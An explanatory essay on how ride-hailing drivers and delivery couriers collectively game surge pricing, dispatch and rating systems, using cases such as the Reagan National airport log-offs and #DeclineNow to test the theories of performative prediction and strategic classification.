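# How workers game pricing, rating and dispatch algorithms, and what this shows about performative prediction

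## Background: platforms that manage workers by algorithm, and predictions that change behaviour

Ride-hailing and delivery platforms are companies whose apps connect customers with drivers and couriers, most of whom work as independent contractors. Uber and DoorDash are two of the largest. The platform's software, rather than a supervisor, prices each job, chooses which worker to offer it to, and keeps scores of past work that affect later offers. Researchers call this algorithmic management. *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016) traces the phrase to a 2015 study of Uber and Lyft drivers. Workers study the software by comparing screenshots in online forums and testing what raises their pay, and they sometimes agree to act together. Researchers call this last step algorithmic collective action, which means a group's coordinated change in behaviour or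 data, made to shift what an algorithm does.

The theory of performative prediction covers models whose use changes the data they are meant to predict. A platform that learns from its workers while they learn from it looks like a clear example, though drivers and couriers may not react in the ways the theory assumes.

### Prices, dispatch and ratings

Surge pricing raises fares and driver pay when ride requests exceed available drivers. Uber sets it separately for small zones of a city and updates it often, based mainly on how many riders want a trip and how many drivers are free. It also uses forecasts of market conditions, and staff sometimes cap the price in an emergency. Drivers see the busy zones on a map, shaded from light orange to dark red. According to Uber's *How surge pricing works*, the extra pay appears on the offer as a multiplier, an added sum or part of an upfront fare, depending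 on the city.

The company wants the higher price to attract drivers and deter some riders until supply and demand match again, so the rule works only if people react to it. Sometimes they overreact. Drivers told Rosenblat and Stark that they would converge on a surging area, find enough cars already there, and watch the surge disappear. "Don't chase the surge" was standard forum advice to newcomers. The study drew on about 1,350 items, mostly from five driver forums over nine months in 2014 and 2015, plus seven interviews. This evidence shows that some drivers had this experience, but not how often it happened.

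Dispatch is the automatic assignment of offers to workers. Uber at first gave each request to the closest free driver. It now waits a few seconds, collects the nearby riders and drivers into a batch, and pairs them to reduce the average wait. Suppose rider A is two minutes from driver 1 and three from driver 2, while rider B is three minutes from driver 1 and ten from driver 2. If A asks first, the old method sends driver 1 to A and driver 2 to B, so the average wait is six minutes. Batching sends driver 2 to A and driver 1 to B, so both riders wait three minutes. The closest driver is therefore no longer guaranteed the job.

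Matching also depends on more than distance. Uber's privacy notice for drivers (2026) lists the requested destination, traffic and historical data among the factors. Uber also says in the notice that it uses trip data, which includes acceptance and cancellation rates, to train machine-learning models for services such as matching. Drivers' behaviour can therefore shape the model that later dispatches them. DoorDash's *How do I get matched with offers?* lists whether the courier is online, their location, their ratings and rewards tier, how past deliveries went, and whether they carry equipment such as a pizza bag. It gives no weights, and DoorDash reserves the right to change the factors.

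Platforms use ratings to decide who may stay and, increasingly, who gets the better offers. Uber's *How star ratings work* defines a driver's rating as the average of the last 500 scores from riders, excluding low scores for things like traffic. In Minneapolis–St Paul, Uber (2023) expected drivers to keep a rating of at least 4.5 out of five. DoorDash's *Dasher Ratings Explained* sets a minimum rating of 4.2 and requires couriers to complete 90% of the orders they accept. It sets no minimum for the acceptance rate, which is the share of offers a courier accepts.

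Workers who use that last freedom can lose priority or pay. DoorDash's *Overall Dasher Rating* describes a score built from six factors, including acceptance rate, that determines whether couriers get Silver, Gold or Platinum status. Platinum couriers get priority on all offers, followed by Gold, Silver and then everyone else. Uber has similar schemes. One of them, Advantage Mode, required an acceptance rate of at least 25%, a cancellation rate of at most 8%, a 4.85-star rating and a minimum score for driving style. Drivers who missed any of these requirements did not get an extra 5% per trip on eligible rides, and they received more of their requests through Trip Radar, which is separate from the requests Uber sends directly to one driver.

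The signals differ a good deal in how far a worker can move them.

| Signal | What it affects | The worker's control |
|---|---|---|
| Being online | Surge pricing, dispatch | Full over one's own status, slight over the zone's total |
| Location | Surge pricing, dispatch | High, at the price of fuel and time |
| Accepting or declining | Dispatch, through status tiers | Full, but each refusal gives up a job |
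| Completing or cancelling | Status and access to the app | High, apart from emergencies and closed shops |
| Stars | Status and access to the app | Indirect, since customers award them |
| Customer demand, weather, time of day | Surge pricing, dispatch | None |

The first row matters most for collective action, because a driver can log off at will, but in a zone with a hundred free drivers this cuts the supply by only one per cent. Acceptances, by contrast, count towards a worker's personal score, so a worker acting alone can expect some effect.

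### The forecast that fills the road

If a navigation app forecasts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to that road and fill it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give this example of a self-negating prediction in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field. As an invented illustration, suppose the trip takes 45 minutes minus half the forecast, because a shorter forecast draws in more cars. The only accurate forecast is then 30 minutes. A forecast of 20 minutes produces a 35-minute trip, and a forecast of 40 produces a 25-minute trip.

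A prediction can also make the predicted outcome more likely. The earlier paper *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) describes a bank that judges a loan applicant likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

One number is enough to describe a trip time. A machine-learning model makes predictions about a whole population, so Perdomo and colleagues work with a probability distribution, which records how common each combination of features and outcome is. Write x for a person's features, y for the outcome, and θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that fix how it behaves. The distribution map is the function from a deployed model to the data that people produce under it:

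θ ↦ D(θ), where D(θ) is a probability distribution over pairs (x, y).

Standard machine learning assumes that the data distribution D(θ) is the same for every setting of the model's parameters θ. A dispatch model that predicts whether a courier will deliver on time can break this assumption. The typical courier might accept 40% of offers if the model ignores acceptance rates, but 70% if it rewards high ones, so the data would depend on the model even though the couriers were the same.

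In the traffic example, the prediction changes only the outcome y. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) studies only this case, using the example of a heart-disease forecast that changes a patient's treatment but cannot change their smoking history. Couriers can also change x, which includes where they wait, what they accept and when they are online. The distribution map covers both kinds of change.

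The map D(θ) depends only on the deployed model, so deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution of data. This assumption fails if drivers learn a trick or stop trusting the surge map in between. The platform can generally observe D(θ) only for models it has deployed, and has to guess it for the others.

On its own, the formalism rules out very little. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) holds that performative predictions occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) counts even adversarial attacks, small changes to an input that flip a model's answer, as instances. The function describing how data respond to a model can take almost any form, so it can fit almost any behaviour. The theory becomes testable when it adds assumptions about either how much the data can change when the model changes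 or what individual people are trying to do.

### Best responses

Strategic classification makes the second kind of assumption. In this theory each person changes their features, at a cost, to get a better decision from a known rule. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set it up as a game with two moves. First the institution publishes a rule f and commits to it. Then each person, who starts with features x and knows the rule, picks new features x′ to maximise

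f(x′) − c(x, x′).

Here f(x′) is the value of the decision to the person, and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing x to x′. The maximising x′ is the person's best response. The paper's opening example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Parents who know this can improve their child's chance of admission by filling an attic with books nobody reads.

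Suppose a courier earns an extra $10 for a score of 80 or more, and each additional point takes effort worth $2 to the courier. A courier at 77 would put in $6 worth of effort to reach 80 and come out $4 ahead, but would stop there because further points earn nothing. A courier at 74 would need $12 worth of effort to gain the same $10, so would not try. Every courier less than five points below 80 therefore moves up to 80. At exactly five points below, the effort and the gain cancel out, and Hardt and colleagues assume that an indifferent person stays where they are. The result is a gap in the scores just below 80 and a spike at 80.

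Repeating this for every courier gives a distribution map. Perdomo and colleagues fit strategic classification into their framework this way, by drawing a person from the original population, replacing x with that person's best response, and leaving y unchanged.

A platform that foresees this can raise the threshold to 85. Only couriers who started above 80 can afford to reach it, so the rule picks out almost exactly the group that a threshold of 80 would have picked if nobody had reacted. But couriers who started between 80 and 85 now spend up to $10 to get what their original score would have brought them for free.

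DoorDash's status tiers come fairly close to this example, since couriers can see their score and get a reward for crossing a line. The effort needed to raise the score fits less well, because each point is harder to gain as the score rises, and the effort also depends on how bad the unwanted jobs are. DoorDash computes the acceptance rate over the last 100 offers, so accepting a new offer raises the rate only when the courier refused the offer that drops out of the window. If a courier's refusals are evenly spread, gaining one point takes two and a half acceptances on average at 60% and ten at 90%.

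The assumption that y stays the same is also questionable here. A courier who raises their acceptance rate is accepting more jobs, which is what the platform wanted, whereas unread books don't make a child a better pupil. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the same formula can describe self-improvement as well as gaming. For couriers, the two may be hard to tell apart.

### Where the ideas come from

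Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace this worry to 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that an economic forecast published with enough authority changes the activity it describes and so invalidates itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, replied that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. The 30-minute forecast above is such a case. In the 1970s two economists raised the same problem in policy-making. Charles Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, and Robert Lucas argued that statistical relationships estimated under one policy can fail under the next because people revise their expectations. Hardt, Megiddo and their colleagues brought Goodhart's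 problem into machine learning in 2016 with strategic classification. Perdomo and colleagues generalised it in 2020 and asked when repeated retraining converges on a stable model. Later work added performative power, a measure of how much a platform can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. Morgenstern had in mind one public forecast for a whole economy, whereas the machine-learning theory has a separate prediction for each person. Ride-hailing platforms use both, since the surge map is close to a public forecast and dispatch works driver by driver.

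### Three questions for every case

It is easy to read too much into stories of workers outwitting an app, because people can mistake a visible reaction by drivers for a successful one. It helps to ask separately whether people responded to the system, whether their response changed the prices, offers or scores it produced, and whether the workers gained after subtracting lost jobs, fuel and waiting time.

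The answers can differ within a single episode. Drivers in Rosenblat and Stark's account responded to surge pricing by rushing to the zone, and said the price fell when they arrived. Those who got there too late had driven across town for a fare that was no longer available.

Each question also needs its own evidence. Forum posts and interviews can show that people responded. Showing that they moved a price requires price records and some estimate of what the price would have been otherwise, since surges also rise and fade when drivers do nothing to influence them. Showing a gain requires earnings data for the workers who took part and a fair comparison with what they would otherwise have made, and it also matters whether other drivers earned less as a result. Drivers on the forums most often show off their success with a screenshot of a high surge price, which shows what the app displayed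 at one moment but not why the price was high or whether the driver got a fare at that rate.

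## Logging off together to raise surge prices

Surge pricing counts only the drivers who are logged in, so a group can log off together, wait until the software raises the price, and log back on to collect it. Drivers were discussing this online by 2015. In *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms*, Yu, Ma and Wierman (2022) quote a London forum thread from that year: "Less supply high demand = surge". They also quote a 2016 post about Los Angeles airport, whose author wanted drivers to take turns at the entrance with a sign reading "stay logged off until 2.5x".

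### From forum posts to an airport car park

*Hands on the Wheel* (Möhlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) examines how Uber drivers regain some control from the software. It lists guessing, resisting, switching and gaming among their methods. According to an August 2017 University of Warwick press release about the research, *Uber drivers are gaming the system and even going offline en masse*, the team interviewed drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 posts on the forum UberPeople.net. Most of the drivers also used rival apps such as Lyft, Juno and Gett, and took whichever ride came first. A driver who logs off Uber therefore loses less money, because they can still earn elsewhere.

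The press release reproduces one exchange about a mass log-off, in which a driver tells the others to stay logged off until there is a surge and a second driver warns that Uber will find out. The first replies that Uber already knows "cos it happens every week" and adds, "Deactivation en masse coming soon." The university takes this as the announcement of a log-off, but the driver may be joking about the punishment, since "deactivation" is also the usual word for a platform closing a driver's account. Either way, the exchange shows that one driver wanted a log-off but doesn't show how many others joined. Zalmanson later made the fairly modest claim to ABC News that the team had found "some incidents where drivers attempted to coordinate online".

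The best-documented case is from May 2019, at Reagan National Airport outside Washington. In *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, the local television station WJLA described a parking lot where 120 to 150 Uber and Lyft drivers waited for the evening rush, sometimes for hours. Several times a night they all switched off their apps for a minute or two, then turned them back on once the fare had risen enough. Youn (2019), in *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*, quotes a driver who said they knew when the planes landed and turned the apps off five minutes before. The driver said the surge would reach $10, $12 or sometimes $19, and then "Everyone will get the surge." The drivers said they did this because the pay no longer covered their expenses, and complained that Uber kept 35% to 40% of the fare.

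Lyft replied that it treats such behaviour as possible fraud and can remove drivers from the platform for it. It also said that most of its drivers make $20 an hour on average. Uber told ABC News that the practice was "neither widespread or permissible" and that it had technical safeguards against it. Drive United, a drivers' group, didn't deny the log-offs and blamed years of falling pay.

In June WJLA ran a second report, in which drivers said that coordinated log-offs were happening across the country. Digital Trends' *Uber drivers reportedly triggering higher fares through Surge Club* names one of them as Dustin, whose YouTube channel for drivers had over 20,000 subscribers. These reports don't establish how common the log-offs were. The drivers who talked to reporters knew their own airports and forums, and Uber had an obvious reason to play the matter down. Zalmanson thought that only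 Uber could detect the pattern with near certainty, because only Uber can see how many drivers log off at once.

### A game for two drivers

A driver who logs off alone risks losing a fare to someone who stayed online. Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, worked out when the risk is worth taking. In their simplest model two drivers wait for D customers, where D is an average between one and two. A demand of 1.5, for example, could mean that one customer and two customers are equally likely. The software sees S drivers online and sets

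fare = base fare + maximum surge × (D − S) / D

if S is smaller than D, and charges only the base fare otherwise. A driver who has logged off then comes back and tries to get a customer before the software lowers the price again.

In an example with two drivers, the base fare is $10, the maximum surge is $10 and demand is 1.5 rides. If both drivers stay online, there is no surge, and each has a 75% chance of a $10 fare, worth $7.50 on average. If one logs off, the fare rises by a third of the maximum surge, to $13.33. The driver who stayed online is first in line and is certain to get that fare. The driver who logged off has a 50% chance of the same fare from the remaining demand, worth $6.67 on average. If both log off, the fare rises to $20, and when they return each has a 75% chance of that fare, worth $15 on average.

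The best choice now depends on the other driver. If the other stays online, logging off cuts a driver's expected income from $7.50 to $6.67. If the other logs off, logging off too raises it from $13.33 to $15. So there are two Nash equilibria (outcomes in which neither driver gains by switching alone), one with both drivers online and one with both offline. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

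Other values of demand and surge give different games with the same formula.

| Average income per driver | Demand 1.5, maximum surge $10 | Demand 1.2, maximum surge $5 | Demand 1.9, maximum surge $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both online | $7.50 | $6.00 | $9.50 |
| Online while the other is offline | $13.33 | $10.83 | $14.74 |
| Offline while the other is online | $6.67 | $2.17 | $13.26 |
| Both offline | $15.00 | $9.00 | $19.00 |
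| Kind of game | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Logging off always pays |

With a demand of 1.2 and a maximum surge of $5, each driver would earn $9 if both logged off but only $6 if both stayed online. But each does better by staying online whatever the other does, so neither logs off. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to log off is hard to keep because every driver gains by breaking it. With a demand of 1.9, there are nearly enough customers for both drivers. A driver who logs off will probably find a rider anyway, so logging off is worthwhile even for a driver who expects the other to stay online.

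In the stag hunt, a driver has to guess what the other will do. With the numbers above, logging off pays if the other driver has more than a one in three chance of joining in. That may help explain why the best-known case comes from an airport lot. Drivers who wait there together every night can agree on when to log off and see who does, while members of a forum mostly can't. Schröder and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary city trips, where drivers have no central place to meet.

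### What changes when riders refuse to pay

So far the riders have paid any fare the app showed them. Schröder and colleagues also consider elastic demand, which means that some riders give up as the price rises. In their version the number who still book is

D × (1 − δ × surge),

where δ is the share of riders lost for each extra dollar. Suppose that 3% leave per dollar, which matches the most price-sensitive riders they plot. In the stag hunt above, if both drivers log off, the fare still reaches $20, but 30% of the riders leave. Each driver then makes $10.50 and not $15. A driver who stays online while the other is offline still makes $13.33, so keeping to the agreement no longer pays. The stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma.

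A cap on the surge is the obvious remedy, and it can work if riders will pay any price. With a demand of 1.5, lowering the maximum surge from $10 to $5 turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, and both drivers stay online. But if riders are price-sensitive, a cap can have the opposite effect. An example is a market where demand is 2, so each driver has a customer at the base fare, and 3% of riders leave for each dollar the price rises.

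Lowering the maximum surge from $15 to $5 makes each surge smaller but gives the two drivers a reason to cause one. With a $15 maximum, a driver who logs off alone raises the fare to $17.50, but so many riders leave that this driver averages about $9.63, less than the $10 available when both are online. Both therefore stay online. With a $5 maximum, the fare rises only to $12.50, few riders leave, and the driver who logs off alone averages $10.63. The other driver then gains by logging off too, because each earns $12.75 when both are offline.

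Schröder and colleagues conclude from results like this that capping the surge is not an effective response. That seems too strong as a general rule, since a cap works in their own model when riders are insensitive to price. Many riders may well be insensitive to price late at night at an airport, when few trains or buses run. Schröder and colleagues prefer more public transport, which gives riders an alternative, and shared rides, which need fewer cars for the same number of passengers.

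### A car park with 160 drivers

Two drivers can move the price a lot, but if the maximum surge is $20 and 150 drivers face demand for 150 rides, one driver logging off alone raises the fare by about 13 cents. Schröder and colleagues calculate how small a group must be for a driver to profit from logging off alone when there is one customer per driver. With a $10 base fare, a $10 maximum surge and the same 3% loss of riders per dollar, this works only in a group of two, and drivers in larger groups need an agreement.

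Schröder and colleagues built a larger model, loosely based on Reagan National Airport, to see how much drivers could gain by agreeing to log off together. It has 160 drivers, two ride requests a minute, 30-minute round trips, a base fare of $16 and a maximum surge of $20. If everyone stays online, about 100 drivers are idle at any time and each driver makes $12 an hour. Surge starts only when fewer than 60 idle drivers are online, so the first 40 log-offs don't raise fares.

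The drivers' joint income is highest when 91 of the 160 are offline. The fare rises to $27.14 and about 29% of riders leave, but joint income still goes up by a fifth, to an average of $14.39 an hour per driver. Online drivers make about $33 an hour and offline drivers make nothing, so the group has to take turns. In the simulation, each driver stays offline for at most 20 minutes and then has to complete a ride before going offline again. With those rules, the model produces short, repeated surges much like the ones at the airport.

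Schröder and colleagues chose some of these numbers partly because they produce surges. The simulation therefore shows that the incentives are enough to cause log-offs, but provides little evidence of how often real drivers face them. It also counts the whole fare as the driver's income, although the Reagan drivers' main complaint was the share that Uber kept.

Yu and colleagues are more pessimistic about drivers' income. In their model, all drivers in a neighbourhood repeatedly go offline when the price falls below one level and return when it rises to a higher one. They prove that this cycle can be a Nash equilibrium. A driver who returned early, while everyone else was offline, would have to drive a long way to pick up a rider, and one who left early would lose time waiting for the next peak. But they also prove that in dense markets, where pick-ups are short, any such cycle leaves drivers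 worse off in total than a steady price would.

Their worked example shows why. If no rider will pay more than $10 above what the trip costs the driver, the steady price is $8. In the cycle, the price swings between $3 and $9, and nobody is online half of the time. All the drivers who turned up during that half still need a rider, so the price has to drop until enough people book, and most bookings come when it is low. The average price paid is $5.25. After the cost of waiting, a driver's gain per trip falls from about $7.33 to $1.61. Riders do better overall, at least assuming that those who find no car give up.

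The two models disagree because they treat withheld supply differently. The airport model starts with more drivers than are needed, and the drivers sell fewer rides at a higher price. In the model of Yu and colleagues, every driver who arrives eventually takes a rider, so withholding supply changes only when rides happen. Reagan, with a full lot, drivers waiting for hours and a base fare below which the price can't fall, looks more like the airport model. The explanation about long pick-ups also fits a city centre better than an airport, where all the riders are at the terminal. Yu and colleagues also compare the cycle with an ideal steady price, set by a platform that wants the best outcome for everyone. Drivers who think the ordinary fare is too low could do worse than they would at that ideal price and still do better than they did at what Uber was actually paying.

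No public earnings records show which of these happened at Reagan, but the driver's statement that everyone gets the surge is hard to believe as stated. At two requests a minute, a 20-minute surge covers about 40 rides, and the lot held 120 to 150 drivers. Most would have had to wait for a later surge or take a ride at the ordinary price.

### What 28 million price quotes can show

Outsiders can track Uber's prices even though they can't count the drivers who log off. Between 31 May and 25 June 2019, Schröder and colleagues collected about 28 million Uber price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents. Of these routes, 63 started at airports, 23 at convention centres and 12 at train stations, and the other 39 were city trips. They requested a new estimate every 2 to 30 seconds for three to seven days at each location.

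A fare can go up because heavy traffic makes the trip longer or because of surge pricing. To isolate the surge, the researchers calculated the ordinary fare from Uber's charges per mile and per minute and subtracted it from the quoted fare. They divided the surge by the ordinary fare to make a short trip in Chennai comparable with a long one in Chicago, and measured how much this ratio changed from one minute to the next.

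They sorted these changes into three groups. In many minutes the price does not change. Small changes come from rounding and from traffic, which builds up and clears over hours. Large changes come from surge, which can raise the price by up to 80% within minutes. To separate the small changes from the large, they fitted two bell curves centred on zero. At places with surges, the narrow curve has a typical width of about 0.3% of the ordinary fare per minute, and the wide one about 5%. The width of the wide curve measures how sharply surges change the price, and its share of the data measures how much of the time surges are happening.

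Surges were both strong and frequent at Reagan National and at places in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai. San Francisco's airport had strong surges but fewer of them, and Brussels and Johannesburg had almost none. The locations are spread out along both measures rather than falling into neat groups, so any line between suspicious and ordinary places is a matter of judgement.

This method separates surge from traffic, but it can't tell whether drivers or riders caused a surge, because both cause fast changes in the same price. To distinguish the two, the researchers needed evidence about demand, which they examined most closely at Reagan.

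On 4 June 2019, more than two weeks after the news reports, the fare at the airport still jumped repeatedly between seven in the evening and three in the morning. Each surge lasted about 20 minutes and peaked at about $10. Uber had by then capped the surge in response to the reports, so the equal peaks are not evidence of collusion. The timing is better evidence, because the surges came every 30 to 40 minutes and neither taxi records nor plane landings had such a rhythm. The correlation between the surge and the number of seats on arriving planes was at most 0.31 that evening, and about 0.39 on other evenings. Uber Black, the company's premium service, hardly surged at the airport that day, which is also evidence against a general rush of customers.

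This seems at first to conflict with the drivers' account, because if they logged off five minutes before each landing, the surges should have followed the planes. But planes landed at Reagan about every two minutes, so almost any moment was five minutes before a landing. The drivers may have been timing their log-offs in some other way while believing that they followed the flight schedule, or they may have been waiting for a few large arrivals.

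The evidence for collusion at Reagan is the price pattern and drivers who described on camera what they were doing. Elsewhere the researchers have only the price pattern, which can have other causes. A train brings several hundred people to a station at once, and all 12 station routes had strong surges. Drivers could also make the price rise and fall without any agreement by rushing to a surging zone and leaving when the price collapses, as Rosenblat and Stark's drivers described. Yu and colleagues cite research in which a pricing rule that switches between a high and a low price causes cycles by itself. Schröder and colleagues accept that confirming an artificial shortage may require observing the drivers directly, but they think the resemblance to Reagan makes such shortages likely in several cities.

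### Changing the surge rule

The Los Angeles post in 2016 was about waiting for a multiplier of 2.5, while the Reagan drivers in 2019 talked about dollars. Between those dates, Uber had begun to replace multiplied surge with added surge. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2019) explains the theory behind the change. Nazerzadeh worked at Uber as well as at the University of Southern California. Under a multiplier of 1.6, a driver earns an extra $6 on a trip with a standard fare of $10 and an extra $30 on a $50 trip. Under an added surge of $7.80, the driver earns an extra $7.80 on either one, though the amount is adjusted somewhat for very long trips.

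Uber's problem was that drivers picked trips by length. A surge may be over in minutes, but a driver who starts a long trip during one keeps the higher rate throughout, while a driver who takes a short trip may come back to find the surge gone. With a multiplier, drivers can therefore earn more by refusing short trips during a surge and long trips outside it, so as not to miss the next one. Adding the same sum to every trip raises pay per minute most on short trips, which removes much of the reason to refuse them. Garg and Nazerzadeh checked this against data from RideAustin, a ride-hailing service in Texas, and found that adding a sum gave drivers less reason to refuse trips than a multiplier did.

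Their model follows one driver, who takes the prices and the flow of requests as given. It doesn't cover a group of drivers who change the price together, and added surge does nothing to stop such a group. Added surge may even make it a little easier for drivers to agree to log off together, because they no longer have to worry about who will get a short trip.

Yu and colleagues propose a minimum price to prevent log-offs. In their example, drivers are online for only half of each cycle, but all the drivers who arrive over the full cycle must find riders in that half. Riders must therefore book at twice the usual rate while drivers are online, which happens only if the price falls far enough to double demand, to $6 in the version above. A minimum price of, say, $7 would stop the cycle from continuing. The proof covers only cycles in which drivers base their decisions on two fixed price levels,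 so a group with a more elaborate plan might get around the minimum.

Raising surge prices more slowly would also remove the incentive to log off, but Yu and colleagues consider this impractical. A driver who makes $20 an hour gives up about 33 cents for each minute of waiting, so the surge would have to grow by less than that per minute. At that rate, a real shortage after a concert would last much longer.

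A more recent proposal, Yu and Ma's *Iterative Network Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms* (2024), would take into account where a trip ends, whereas surge depends only on where it begins. On weekday mornings in Chicago before the pandemic, more than 4,000 trips an hour ended downtown and only slightly more than 1,000 started there. A driver who takes someone downtown is likely to wait or drive back empty, and so has a reason to refuse the trip. The proposal would add a small sum to the price of trips towards places with too many drivers and adjust it every week based on the previous week's results. In simulations with Chicago data, this improved outcomes considerably. But the model assumes that drivers always follow the platform's instructions, so it leaves out group log-offs.

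Fares have also become harder to observe. According to *Monopoly Busters Caucus Co-Chairs Press Uber and Lyft*, from the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, Consumer Reports found that both companies routinely charge customers significantly different prices for rides ordered at about the same time, with a gap of 50% on one route in Minneapolis. If that is normal, anyone repeating the 2019 measurements today would need quotes from many accounts, because one customer's price would no longer represent the market. Outsiders would then find it harder to detect another case like the one at Reagan airport.

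### What the log-offs mean for the theory

In strategic classification, a person's best response depends only on the published rule and on their own features and costs. The drivers in the stag hunt need more information than this to choose, because logging off is worth $6.67 if the other driver stays online and $15 if the other driver logs off too. The value of the decision would have to be f(x′, the choices of the others) instead of f(x′), and a driver has no best response to the pricing rule alone.

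A platform that relied on the individual version might test the rule on one driver at a time, find that logging off alone costs each driver 83 cents, and wrongly conclude that the rule was safe. The two drivers could then double their income by agreeing to log off together. The DoorDash couriers who organised under the name #DeclineNow to refuse low offers similarly depended on one another.

The distribution map D(θ) works better at first, because it can include what groups do, but it allows only one distribution for each deployed model. In the stag hunt, the same pricing rule has two stable outcomes: either the drivers in the lot stay online at the base fare, or they log off together several times a night. The outcome depends on whether the drivers trust each other, which is not part of θ. Adding the drivers' expectations to the model could restore a single answer, but the platform can't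 observe those expectations directly, and they can change overnight if a few people put up a sign at the entrance to the car park.

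## Declining jobs and faking location to influence dispatch

Logging off changes the price across a whole zone, but couriers can also try to raise the pay for a single delivery by declining it until the platform offers more. The best-known attempt is #DeclineNow, which two DoorDash couriers, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, started in Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley. According to Bloomberg's *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021), they noticed that when one courier declined a delivery, DoorDash offered it to another for slightly more money. Couriers were independent contractors and could refuse any job, so the two reasoned that enough couriers declining together could set a minimum rate.

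### A floor of $7

In October 2019 they opened a Facebook group that urged couriers to refuse any delivery paying less than $7. By April 2021, when DoorDash's minimum was $3, the group had 40,000 members, and Levy was refusing about 99% of his offers. The membership figure doesn't show how many couriers followed the rule or how many worked in the same place. A courier in Dallas can't raise the pay for an order in Pennsylvania, so the tactic depends on the share of couriers who refuse in each town. The founders thought few couriers were needed in a market as small as the Lehigh Valley.

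The moderators suspended members who questioned the $7 minimum, and called a suspension "a trip to the dungeon". Josie Lindström, a former moderator, told Bloomberg that she had suspended hundreds of people because "It has to be all of us, or it doesn't work". She later quit because, she said, the atmosphere was toxic. Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies gig work, thought the shaming might partly explain any success the group had, since people rarely stick to such an agreement if breaking it has no consequences. But the moderators could punish only what they saw on the forum, so a member who accepted a $4 order without mentioning it was hard to catch.

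Some couriers objected to the rule. Amy Lee, who delivers near Dallas and runs a blog about gig work, argued that one minimum makes little sense across towns with different costs and order volumes. The value of a $7 order also depends on distance. At 57.5 cents a mile, the IRS allowance for car costs at the time, it leaves $5.85 after a two-mile trip but only $1.25 after a ten-mile one. In Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers' #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay*, one member said that the $7 was a sort of universal wage floor and that the group encouraged people to set their own higher standards for longer trips.

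### Hiding the tip

Couriers who decline orders below a minimum need to know what each order pays, but DoorDash often doesn't show them the full amount. The offer screen shows a guaranteed amount, which can leave out part of a large tip. Stephanie Vigil, a DoorDash courier and Colorado state legislator, gave an example in Fortune (2023). A customer pays a $3 delivery fee, most of which goes to the courier, and adds a $10 tip. The courier may see an offer of $4 or $8, and learns the full amount only after delivering the food.

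DoorDash has given two reasons for showing couriers only the minimum. In 2019 it told them that this gave more of them a chance at high-value deliveries. It later said that many drivers had repeatedly declined orders without high tips, as KQED reported. Both reasons make sense if the aim is to get every order delivered, because a courier who sees $4 and hopes for $13 may accept an order that pays only $4, a result Vigil compared to a slot machine.

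Hidden tips weaken the $7 rule. A courier who follows it strictly will turn down some orders that would have paid $13, and couriers outside the campaign have an extra reason to accept the low offers that members refuse. To see the full pay in advance, some #DeclineNow members used an old version of the DoorDash app, and others used Para, a separate app that showed tips. DoorDash said Para broke its terms of service, and the app soon stopped working with DoorDash.

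### Did pay go up?

Members said they had raised pay across the country, but Bloomberg found no reliable way to measure the effect. There is reasonable evidence for the basic mechanism. According to DoorDash's *How Dasher Pay Works*, base pay runs from $2 to more than $10 per offer, and offers less popular with couriers pay more. DoorDash doesn't say whether it raises pay after each refusal or predicts which offers will be unpopular. The figure of 25 cents per refusal comes from couriers' posts on forums such as Reddit.

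*Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024), which models the campaign, quotes a post by the labour activist James Farrar about a delivery he refused for 90 minutes on Deliveroo, a British delivery company. Over that time the offer rose 52%, from £6.04 to £9.20. Few customers will wait 90 minutes for dinner, though, and one case doesn't show how often offers rise when a courier holds out.

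A Facebook group of couriers ran an informal test, which Lee published. Couriers who accepted every offer made $12.41 an hour before expenses, and those who refused low offers made $21.15. Each figure covers a little more than nine hours of work. The gap is wider after car costs. Couriers who accepted everything earned 68 cents a mile and those who refused low offers earned $1.26, so at 57.5 cents a mile for the car, they kept about $1.90 and $11.50 an hour, respectively.

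Sigg and colleagues cite this test as evidence that the #DeclineNow strategy works, but it compares picky couriers with unpicky ones. A picky courier would do better even if refusals never changed prices, because other couriers would take the worst orders. To find the campaign's effect, researchers would have to compare pay for similar orders in towns where many couriers refuse and towns where few do, and nobody outside DoorDash seems to have the data for that.

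DoorDash also sets the base pay from which the increases start. Couriers told KQED that the lowest base pay had dropped from $3 to $2. If each refusal adds 25 cents, it takes four more refusals to reach the same pay as before.

### The price of refusing in 2026

DoorDash still lets couriers decline any offer, but it rewards those who decline less often. In 2021, couriers who accepted at least 70% of offers could qualify for "Top Dasher" status, which gave them priority for new orders and let them work when the app was limiting the number of couriers. Dasher Rewards has since replaced Top Dasher. According to Ridesharing Driver, a website for gig workers, the change added an acceptance requirement to perks that previously had none, including access to catering orders.

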